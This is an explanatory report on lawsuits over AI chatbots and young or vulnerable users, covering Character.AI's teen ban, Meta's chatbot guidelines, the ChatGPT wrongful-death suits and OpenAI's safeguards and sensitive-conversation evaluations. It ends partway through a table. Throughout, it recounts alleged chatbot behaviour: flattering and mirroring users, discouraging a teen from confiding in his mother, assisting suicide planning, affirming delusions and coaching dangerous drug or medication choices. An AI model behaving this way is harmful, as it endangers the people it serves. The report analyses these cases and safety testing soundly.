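Character.AI was under pressure from several directions when it announced the ban. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating how chatbots from seven companies affected children. That month the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had also reported on a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The newest federal lawsuits had been filed six weeks before the announcement (Creative Collaboration, *Character.AI*, 2025). The company credited regulators, news reports, safety experts and parents for its decision. It did not credit the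 people suing it, but a defendant has good reason not to, so the omission is only weak evidence of how much the lawsuits mattered.

The ban affected about 10 per cent of some 20 million users. This estimate is based on the ages users gave, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, and many children give a false age. TechBriefly adds that earlier safeguards had already reduced the number of under-18s, so the ban lost the company fewer users than it would have a year earlier.

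### The settlements and the bankruptcy

Garcia's case ended in a settlement, and a court order of 7 January 2026 confirmed its dismissal, according to Legal Newsline. Character.AI and Google also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, Texas and New York. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) counts five settled cases in all. The parties have not disclosed the financial terms. A settlement is not in itself an admission of liability, and no court had found either company liable.

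Because these cases settled, no jury will decide whether the app contributed to a child's death, whether its human-like design made it defective, or how much responsibility Google had. The settlements also ended Garcia's chance to obtain the company's internal records and use them at trial. She had expected them to show how the app got its 12+ rating, and believed that the company should still have the original versions of edited replies. Other developers have learned that offering companionship to teenagers can lead to expensive litigation, but they have not learned which features are most dangerous.

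On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Kentucky had sued the company in January, alleging that its chatbots led children into self-harm. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The company planned a court-supervised sale and said it would wind down the service if it found no suitable buyer.

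Lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the failure. According to Garcia's complaint, the service cost $30 million a month to run in 2024 and had about 139,000 subscribers. At $9.99 each, they would have brought in roughly $1.4 million a month. Costs may have fallen after the Google deal, when the company reportedly stopped building its own models, but judging by these figures, it appears to have had serious financial problems before the first family sued.

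### Meta's rules for conversations with children

At Meta, a leak to journalists prompted the change. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal documents suggesting that company guidelines allowed Meta's chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to comment on their attractiveness. Nolan reports that a Meta spokesperson told Fortune the examples were inaccurate and that the company had removed them. The examples must have been in the guidelines for Meta to remove them, so the spokesperson presumably meant that they misrepresented the company's policy.

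Garcia had to infer Character.AI's intentions from chat logs and the look of its app, but Reuters had Meta's written rule, which made it much harder for Meta to blame an unpredictable model. The rule also showed that someone at Meta had considered how a chatbot should talk to a child and written down an answer that the company would not defend in public. Meta withdrew the wording without anyone having to prove that a particular child had been harmed.

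Deleting the examples was a level 2 change. In October 2025 Meta went further and announced controls that would let parents stop their children from chatting with AI characters, block particular ones, and see summaries of the topics their children discussed. It planned to introduce them early in 2026 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. A parent who used the block would impose a level 6 restriction on one child, but teenagers whose parents did nothing would keep their access. Character.AI's ban applied to all minors and was costlier for the company, because chatting with characters was its main business but only one of many features at Meta.

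### Arguments for and against a ban

The best argument for a ban is that the harm may come from the relationship as a whole. In her September testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described chatbots that seem human, mirror a child's emotions, remember personal details and encourage long conversations. A filter that checks messages one at a time may find nothing wrong. A ban is also easier for outsiders to check. A regulator can open an account as a 15-year-old and see whether chat is available, whereas judging whether thousands of characters treat teenagers well would take far more work.

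In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A ban makes sense if teenagers are better off with no companion at all. If the current product is harmful only by the second comparison, redesign would be better, because a ban would also remove whatever good the companion did. The paper's causal claims are mostly hypotheses for others to test, so they do not settle which situation applies.

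The evidence of benefit is also thin. Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families on technology, cites at least two studies suggesting that companion chatbots may help with loneliness, but says the claim is on "shaky ground". It adds that Character.AI can give teenagers a feeling of empathy and non-judgmental support. Losing that could matter to a teenager with nobody else to confide in, even if the average effect is small.

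Ending access abruptly has its own risks. Before the ban took effect, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that it might put some young users at risk of self-harm or suicide and asked the state to issue a public announcement, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Sewell's case supports this concern, because his mother came to see his despondency after losing his phone as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. To limit this risk, Character.AI reduced chat time gradually and gave teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources. The risk is more a reason to phase the service out carefully than to keep it, since the attachment would probably be harder to break a year later.

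The ban also depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI planned to estimate age from a user's conversations, choice of characters and linked social media accounts, and to use outside verification tools. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar doubts alongside praise from child-safety advocates.

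Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes. Suppose that 2 million of 20 million users are minors, and that the system catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of adults. These rates are invented for illustration. The system would miss 400,000 minors and flag 900,000 adults, more than a third of everyone it flagged. A stricter system would catch more minors but also make more adults prove their age.

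The available figures give only hints about compliance. eSafety's guide to the app notes that the ban applies from 25 November 2025 but does not test whether it is enforced. Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban and more than 20 million when it filed for bankruptcy a year later. New adult users may have replaced the teenagers who left, or some teenagers may have stayed on as supposed adults, but the totals are too rounded to distinguish between the two.

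Teenagers who did leave had plenty of alternatives. Knox and colleagues cite a Common Sense Media estimate that 52 per cent of US teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. The US has roughly 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so that is about 10 million users, several times the number of minors Character.AI declared worldwide. Some of the alternatives were less careful. xAI had released a sexually explicit companion in its Grok app, which reportedly had a 12+ rating on Apple devices at the time, and Chai was still not directing users at risk of self-harm to help. Teenagers could easily have moved to a worse service, though these examples don't show how many did. That risk is a reason to set common rules for all companion apps rather than let each company decide.

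Jain also objected that the ban left in place the features that encourage emotional dependence. Better age checks would not fix this, because adults can become dependent too. Pierre, the Belgian user of Chai, was in his thirties.

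## How did the Raine case and later suits change ChatGPT?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He later confided suicidal thoughts to it, and in April 2025 he died by suicide. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. That day OpenAI published an account of how its safeguards could fail, and a week later it announced new safeguards.

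OpenAI faced a harder design problem than Character.AI, which could bar minors from open-ended chat and leave them its other features. ChatGPT is mainly open-ended chat, so OpenAI had to either exclude teenagers from the whole product or recognise dangerous contexts during conversations.

### What the Raines allege and how OpenAI answers

In their complaint against OpenAI, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, was discussing suicide methods with him by January 2025, and was helping him plan his death by April. They also allege that it discouraged him from telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts.

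According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Fortune (2025) adds that the software classed 377 messages as self-harm content. The 1,275 mentions could include replies that urged Adam to call a suicide hotline. The 377 flags are more damaging to OpenAI because, if that count is right, its software repeatedly detected self-harm content, and the Raines allege that the company did nothing about it.

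OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

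*OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron's article for the technology site TechSpot, describes more of the filing. OpenAI claimed Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of medication had made him worse. The logs remain under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading of them. OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid users to seek advice on suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

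OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger than its argument about misuse. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it plausible that Adam would have been in danger without ChatGPT, although a bad reply may also hurt a person with that history most. In its filing, OpenAI calls his use "unforeseeable", among other things, but it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who say they want to hurt themselves, so it had evidently foreseen that some users would raise the subject.

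The 100 referrals suggest that ChatGPT often responded as it should. But they help OpenAI less than they may seem to, because they also suggest that ChatGPT had detected the danger, and they don't show how it responded in the rest of the conversations.

The Raines' claims remain unproven. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped their case with 11 others, over their objection, and paused all 12 until a trial judge took charge. The latest reported step came in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

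### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. This description is compatible with both sides' accounts of Adam's chats, since a chatbot could refer him to help 100 times and still fail badly at other times.

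OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but the way language models work suggests several possibilities. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A disclosure of suicidal thoughts makes up much of a short conversation but very little of one with hundreds of messages, and the other messages may have established an intimate, agreeable tone that the model tends to continue. An overly accommodating reply also influences the next one, so small lapses can build on each other.

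Training may add to the problem if a developer mostly uses short examples to teach a model to handle a crisis, because the model then gets little practice at changing how it responds after weeks of friendly talk. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a model may eventually lose access to an early disclosure.

A long conversation would be riskier than a short one even if the model never drifted. Suppose that each reply independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rules on suicide. The chance of at least one bad reply in *n* replies is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2 per cent for 20 replies and 63 per cent for 1,000. If drift raises the failure rate to 5 in 1,000 for the second half of those 1,000 replies, the chance rises to 95 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show how a safeguard could look dependable in short tests and still fail someone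 who writes to ChatGPT every night for months.

OpenAI admitted two other gaps. Its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content they should have. The company was also still researching how to make the model respond properly when a user disclosed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another.

### The controls that followed

The lawsuit and similar cases clearly affected when OpenAI spoke. In its August post, the company said it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises made it important to share it now. There is weaker evidence that these cases led OpenAI to create the new controls. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, describes the work as already under way and sets out plans for the next 120 days.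 OpenAI had an interest in saying the work had already begun, but it could hardly have designed all of this in a week. The suit probably sped up the work and pushed the company to commit to it publicly.

| Control | Date | Trigger | Who reviews | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to a reasoning model | Announced 2 September 2025 | Software detects signs such as acute distress | Software only, as announced | Nobody |
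| Linked parent and teen accounts | Announced 2 September 2025, launched by late November | Software detects acute distress in a linked teenager | Not stated at the announcement | The linked parent |
| Rules for under-18s | 2025, with a separate teen version in August 2026 | OpenAI treats the user as a minor | No routine human review announced | Nobody, unless a parent has linked an account |
| Age prediction | In use by August 2026 | Software estimates that the user is under 18 | Software | Nobody |
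| Trusted Contact | 7 May 2026 | Software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | A small trained team | One adult the user has chosen |

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between faster models and slower reasoning models. OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Overriding the user's choice mattered because paying users could still choose the sycophantic GPT-4o. In its own tests, OpenAI had found that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

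Routing helps only if the software detects distress, and a person in danger may sound calm. Safeguards that withstand deliberate trickery may also weaken over months of conversation in which a user confides in the chatbot. Even when routing works, it improves the chatbot's reply but doesn't alert another person to the danger.

A parent can link their ChatGPT account to that of a teenager aged 13 or older by sending an email invitation. Age-appropriate rules are on by default. The parent can turn off features such as memory and chat history, and is notified if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. OpenAI said experts would help it design these alerts to support trust between parents and teenagers.

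Like Character.AI's tool for parents, this control helps only parents who know about the account, and they must set up the link before a crisis. A teenager can avoid it by refusing the invitation or opening a second account. Some teenagers have good reason to fear a parent's reaction, and may stop confiding in the chatbot, or in anyone, if they expect it to report them.

If few families use such a voluntary control, that can matter more than the quality of its software. Suppose that 20 per cent of teenagers in danger have an account linked to a parent's, the software detects 80 per cent of crises, and 90 per cent of detected crises produce an alert. Parents would then be alerted to 14.4 per cent of the crises (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9). Perfect detection would raise that only to 18 per cent, while doubling the share of linked accounts would raise it to 28.8 per cent. These figures are invented too,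 and the families who link accounts may be those already paying attention.

OpenAI had long set the same ideal behaviour for all users, but it began adding protections when it knew a user was a minor. Thubron reports that after the lawsuit, the company stopped letting ChatGPT discuss suicide with under-18s, and that a month later it relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics.

In 2025, OpenAI added under-18 principles to the Model Spec that call for extra care across a wider range of subjects. This allows a more useful response than a ban on the topic. A chatbot that refuses to talk about suicide will not give a teenager harmful information, but it may cut off someone who has just disclosed something important. As with OpenAI's other written rules, ChatGPT may follow these principles less reliably in a long conversation.

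In August 2026 OpenAI gathered these protections into a separate version of the product, ChatGPT for Teens. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with built-in safety tools and parental controls* lists self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content among the areas they cover. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive a new kind of alert about eating disorders, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger guardrails, parental controls* (2026).

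Rules for minors don't protect teenagers whom ChatGPT treats as adults. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that the company automatically places users in the teen version if its age-prediction software estimates that they are under 18, or if they give an age between 13 and 17. Unlike linked accounts, this does not depend on a parent. Teenagers without a linked account get stricter replies, but OpenAI has no parent to alert.

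Age estimates will sometimes be wrong, and ChatGPT may not respond properly even when a user states their age. Two anonymous children aged 12 and 16 have sued OpenAI for using their private conversations for training. According to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *OpenAI звинуватили у використанні "страхів, надій та секретів" дітей для навчання ШІ*, the younger child opened an account in early 2026 and told ChatGPT her age. She alleges that it kept discussing her emotional problems and the meals she skipped, and praised her for being brave. OpenAI's rules exclude children under 13, so ChatGPT should not have continued as usual. OpenAI had not responded to reporters' questions about the suit. The site also reports that outside checks found significant gaps in ChatGPT for Teens, a finding OpenAI disputes.

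In August 2025, OpenAI suggested that users might choose someone for ChatGPT to contact in severe cases. Just over eight months later, it introduced this for adults as Trusted Contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.

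Trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to have reviewed in under an hour. If they agree the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It says self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but includes no details or transcript of the chat.

The addition of human review was important because in August 2025 OpenAI had described such review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm others. It could ban those users and report imminent threats to the police, but it did not report self-harm cases, on privacy grounds. Trusted Contact lets the company involve someone outside the chat without calling the police.

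The people who most need this feature may be the least likely to use it. Someone who is isolated may have nobody to nominate, and someone who does not want help can decline to enrol or remove the contact. The advance warning respects the user's choice, but it also gives a person who wants to avoid intervention a chance to stop talking. An hour may be too long in an emergency, and the contact may be asleep. These are drawbacks of a voluntary system. A compulsory one would reach more people in danger, but it would also expose private conversations because imperfect software had flagged them, and it might lead users to hide their thoughts.

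### From teenage suicide to adults and delusion

OpenAI had recognised risks beyond suicide before the next group of lawsuits was filed. Its August post described a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive all day and night. ChatGPT might take this as play, respond with curiosity and so reinforce the belief. OpenAI planned to make the model bring such a user back to reality and recommend rest. Its October 2025 update, which aimed to improve replies to people in distress, also came before the new suits, so the suits cannot have caused it.

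Seven of those suits followed in November, four of them concerning people who had died by suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives their ages: Amaurie Lacey was 17, Zane Shamblin 23, Joshua Enneking 26 and Joseph Ceccanti 48. The other three plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, were living adults who sued over psychological harm.

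Shamblin's case shows why protections for minors could not be enough, since no age check or parental alert would have applied to him. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a 2026 legal commentary, recounts that when he indicated on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT allegedly replied with an affectionate farewell and told him he had done well.

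The seven plaintiffs shared lawyers, who asked the court to handle their cases together with the Raines'. In their motion, published with the San Francisco Superior Court's order, the lawyers blame features that foster dependence: memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, constant availability, and replies that keep the conversation going. They also argue that ChatGPT mirrors paranoid or delusional beliefs instead of challenging them, and that chatbots can cause psychosis. These are one side's arguments, and a set of lawsuits cannot establish the claim about psychosis. OpenAI supported handling the cases together, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected it to raise the same defences in all of them.

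The killing of Suzanne Adams extended the concern to people outside the conversation. In August 2025 her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed her and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits that followed late that year. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court, and about three weeks later Soelberg's estate sued in federal court.

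Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. It also alleges that ChatGPT convinced him his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The estate claims that the deaths would not have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT. That will be hard to prove because, as the estate acknowledges, he had also gone through a divorce in 2018 and struggled with alcohol.

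OpenAI reportedly responded to the federal case on procedural grounds, arguing that the family should not pursue two suits over the same events. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue, partly because they raise different questions. ChatGPT might have encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death but not Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. Developers face a similar distinction, because a safeguard against self-harm may not protect someone the user has come to fear.

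The controls introduced in 2025 and 2026 work less well for delusion than for suicide risk. A deluded user may be excited or sure of himself and show no obvious distress. Trusted Contact responds to talk of self-harm, so a belief that a relative is a spy would not trigger it. A user who becomes suspicious of his contact can also remove that person. The better defence is a model that does not confirm the delusion, but it is hard to keep a model's behaviour steady over a long conversation.

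Human review is supposed to correct the software's mistakes, but it has its own risks if a woman who sued OpenAI anonymously in April 2026 is right. Her complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), concerns a former boyfriend who allegedly came to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. She alleges that OpenAI's software shut down his account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day, treating the ban as a mistake. She says the account contained the names of people he was stalking, including hers. Her allegations are untested, and a reviewer can have good reasons to reverse an automated ban.

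By 2026 families were also suing over medical and drug advice. The parents of Sam Nelson, 19, allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances before his accidental death in May 2025. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Nelson had used an earlier version that was no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). The company gave a similar answer about Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allegedly after GPT-4o guided her off her medication.

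IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the Wan family's lawyers cite OpenAI's own Model Spec against it. They point out that OpenAI gave its rule against reproducing copyrighted text more authority than its guidance on regulated medical advice. They argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and chose not to set one for medical advice. Publishing behaviour rules thus lets outsiders see which contexts a developer protects most strongly, and gives plaintiffs a way to challenge that ranking.

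These later suits affected public views of who could be at risk more clearly than they affected ChatGPT. OpenAI extended alerts to adults through Trusted Contact after several families had sued over adult deaths, but it had already suggested the idea in August 2025. The suits may have helped make the feature a priority, though nothing OpenAI has published confirms this.

### The Habib complaint

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, months after OpenAI introduced parental alerts. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that October. *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), a report by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, gives the family's account. Mathias had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework, cameras and hiking routes, with no sign of excessive use. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus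 Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months the chatbot led him towards nihilism and presented suicide in favourable terms.

At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, he allegedly asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. His parents say it alerted nobody, and he died 23 days later. They also allege that on the night of his death, ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post for afterwards. In a statement carried by LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*, the family says ChatGPT had his age on record throughout. They say police investigators found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named his exposure to these conversations as a contributing factor.

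Neither LBCI's English report nor the press release from the family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) includes a response from OpenAI, so both give the allegations without the company's version of the chats. In the Raine case, OpenAI's version added a good deal to the family's account.

If the family proves that nobody received an alert, what that shows will depend on whether a parent had linked an account to Mathias's, which LBCI's report does not mention. If a parent had, either the software missed a direct question about suicide from a user known to be 15, which should have been among the easiest cases to catch, or OpenAI failed to pass on the warning. If no account was linked, the system may have worked as designed and still left his parents unaware, and the fault would lie in relying on parents to opt in. Mathias's mother said ChatGPT "had twenty-three days to warn a mother", but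 in that case OpenAI may have had no way to reach her. Trusted Contact would not have helped, since it began 15 days after his death and is only for adults.

The family's account also points to a problem that better alerts would not solve. A teenager reading Marcus Aurelius is not obviously at risk, and a filter for words about self-harm might have found nothing until late March. His father describes a few conversations over three months, which is not the heavy use OpenAI had warned about. The relevant change may therefore have happened across separate chats, each of which could have looked harmless.

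In the Nelson and Wan cases, OpenAI answered that the model was no longer available. That will be harder to argue in Mathias's case. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT six weeks before he asked his question on 30 March, so he must have been using a different model there. His lawyers expect his case to join the coordinated proceedings, where their claims centre on the design of GPT-4o, so they may have to show that the defects they allege persisted in later models.

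## Which new tests followed, and what do they measure?

On 27 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published results from new tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card gives the scores, and *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the methods. OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety testing, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

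### How OpenAI built the tests

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each describes a kind of sensitive conversation and the replies OpenAI does and doesn't want from the model. The guide to emotional reliance separates ordinary friendly use from signs that someone is becoming exclusively attached to the chatbot. The guide to mental health covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI chose psychosis and mania first because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It thought its work on suicide already covered depression at its most acute.

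The psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners who helped came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies for training the model, while others rated different models' replies or advised on the general approach.

OpenAI then assembled more than 1,000 conversations for each area that were likely to draw a bad reply. In its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI said these conversations are typically very long and include bad replies from past models in their earlier turns. For instance, a new model might take over after an older one has spent many messages agreeing that aircraft are following the user. Since models tend to continue in the tone already set, the test measures whether the new model can reply well despite those earlier replies. OpenAI had admitted a similar weakness in long conversations in August.

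A second language model grades each reply against OpenAI's policy. The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of replies in which the grader finds nothing the policy forbids, so a reply can pass without helping the user.

### Why the results differ so much

OpenAI compared the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version it released on 3 October. The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI's other measurements showed smaller improvements. The table converts the test scores into reductions in the failure rate so that they can be compared with the other measurements. For example, mental health failures fell from 72.7 to 7.4 per 100 replies, a 90 per cent reduction.

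| Area | Automated test, August to October model | Fall in failures on that test | Estimated fall in real traffic | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 to 0.926 | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 to 0.976 | 95% | about 80% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.77 to 0.91 | 61% | 65% | 52% |

The columns measure different things. The automated test uses hard cases and a machine grader. The traffic estimate covers real conversations, most of which are easier. The clinicians read more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and compared the October model with GPT-4o rather than with the August version of GPT-5. If GPT-4o gave fewer bad replies than the August model, the clinicians would have found a smaller improvement even while agreeing with the machine grader about every reply.

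The traffic figures are probably the best guide to what users experienced, but OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 65 per cent fall could mean that bad replies went from 20 per 100 sensitive conversations to 7, or from 2 to 0.7.

OpenAI also built the new tests around cases in which its existing models were replying badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each reply badly in 500 of the same 10,000 conversations, including 100 in which both do. If a developer builds a test from the old model's 500 failures, the old model will score zero and the new one 80 per cent, although the new one is no safer. The test leaves out the 400 conversations in which only the new model failed.

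OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August model did not score zero. The traffic estimates also suggest that much of the improvement was real by OpenAI's own standard. But OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly reflects how well the model has learned the grading criteria.

The scores are also unstable. When OpenAI published the GPT-5.1 card two weeks later, it gave the same August model 0.688 on emotional reliance instead of 0.507. The addendum had shown a rise from 0.874 to 0.933 on replies to users who express an intention to harm themselves, but in the November table both versions scored 0.893. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. Readers can reasonably trust a jump from 0.27 to 0.93, but not a difference of a few hundredths.

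The November table also complicates OpenAI's plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. On mental health, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 0.466, better than the August default model (0.251) but far worse than the October one (0.944). For users who expressed an intention to harm themselves, the reasoning model still scored higher than the October default, at 0.959 against 0.893. A month after OpenAI announced the plan, the better-scoring model therefore depended on whether the user was delusional or suicidal.

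Clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply was desirable, reaching the same conclusion 71 to 77 per cent of the time. That is better than chance, since two people rejecting replies at random would agree 50 per cent of the time if each rejected half, and 62.5 per cent if each rejected a quarter. OpenAI called the clinicians' reliability "fair". A model that follows OpenAI's policy in 97.6 per cent of hard cases would therefore not satisfy every clinician that often.

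### How many people, and how many false alarms

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of active users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.15 per cent show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *OpenAI Sharpens Its Safety Rules As Users Lean Emotionally On ChatGPT* (2025), a blog post from the same week, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. For 800 million users, 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people and 0.07 per cent is about 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

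With this many users, even a rare failure would affect many people. If ChatGPT replied badly to only 1 in 100 of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week. These numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since a general-purpose chatbot this widely used will have many users whose distress began elsewhere.

Finding these conversations is difficult because they make up such a small share of the total. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of those messages (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99 per cent of the others (its specificity). Both rates are invented. In a million messages:

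- 500 are concerning, and the detector catches 450 of them.
- 999,500 are not concerning, and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, or 9,995.
- Of the 10,445 alerts, 450 are right, which is about 4 per cent.

A human reviewer would have to read about 23 alerts to find one real case. Higher specificity greatly reduces that number at the same sensitivity, as the next table shows.

| Specificity | False alerts per million messages | Share of alerts that are right |
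|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10,000 | 4% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 31% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 82% |

A developer can usually reduce false alerts by making the detector stricter, but the detector will then miss more people in danger. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alerts to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. How many it should tolerate depends on what an alert triggers. Routing a harmless conversation to another model has little effect on the user, while a mistaken message to a relative can do real damage.

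The same arithmetic affects the prevalence estimates. The hypothetical detector would flag just over 1 per cent of messages, about 20 times the true rate, so counting its alerts would greatly overestimate the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can change its figures a lot, and says the figures may change materially as its methods improve.

Repeated alerts are much stronger evidence than a single one, which is a good reason to combine signals from many messages before deciding whether someone is at risk. Hundreds of flagged messages from one account, as the Raines allege in Adam's case, are hard to explain by chance. They could still be false alarms if one harmless habit, such as writing crime fiction, kept setting off the detector, but a reviewer could usually see that quickly.

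### What the 2026 system cards cover

OpenAI now tests something like this. Its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the whole exchange. OpenAI runs them with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. It reports significant gains for Astra on all of them.

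The Astra card also includes tests for users under 18 in six categories: self-harm, emotional reliance, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods or dangerous activities. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, and improved most in the categories for eating disorders and for age-restricted goods or dangerous activities. The test cases are again difficult ones taken from real use, so the scores do not measure how often a teenager will get a bad reply.

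Anthropic divides its tests by how clear the risk is. Some requests come from a simulated user in obvious crisis, some are harmless questions on subjects such as suicide prevention research, and some are ambiguous, such as fiction or an indirect expression of distress. In its post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6 per cent of the clear-risk requests, compared with 97.2 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075 per cent of the harmless requests. Without the harmless requests, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing to discuss suicide at all.

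These scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which look worse, because Anthropic wrote requests for its tests while OpenAI selected conversations in which its models had failed. OpenAI warns against comparing scores even across its own system cards.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
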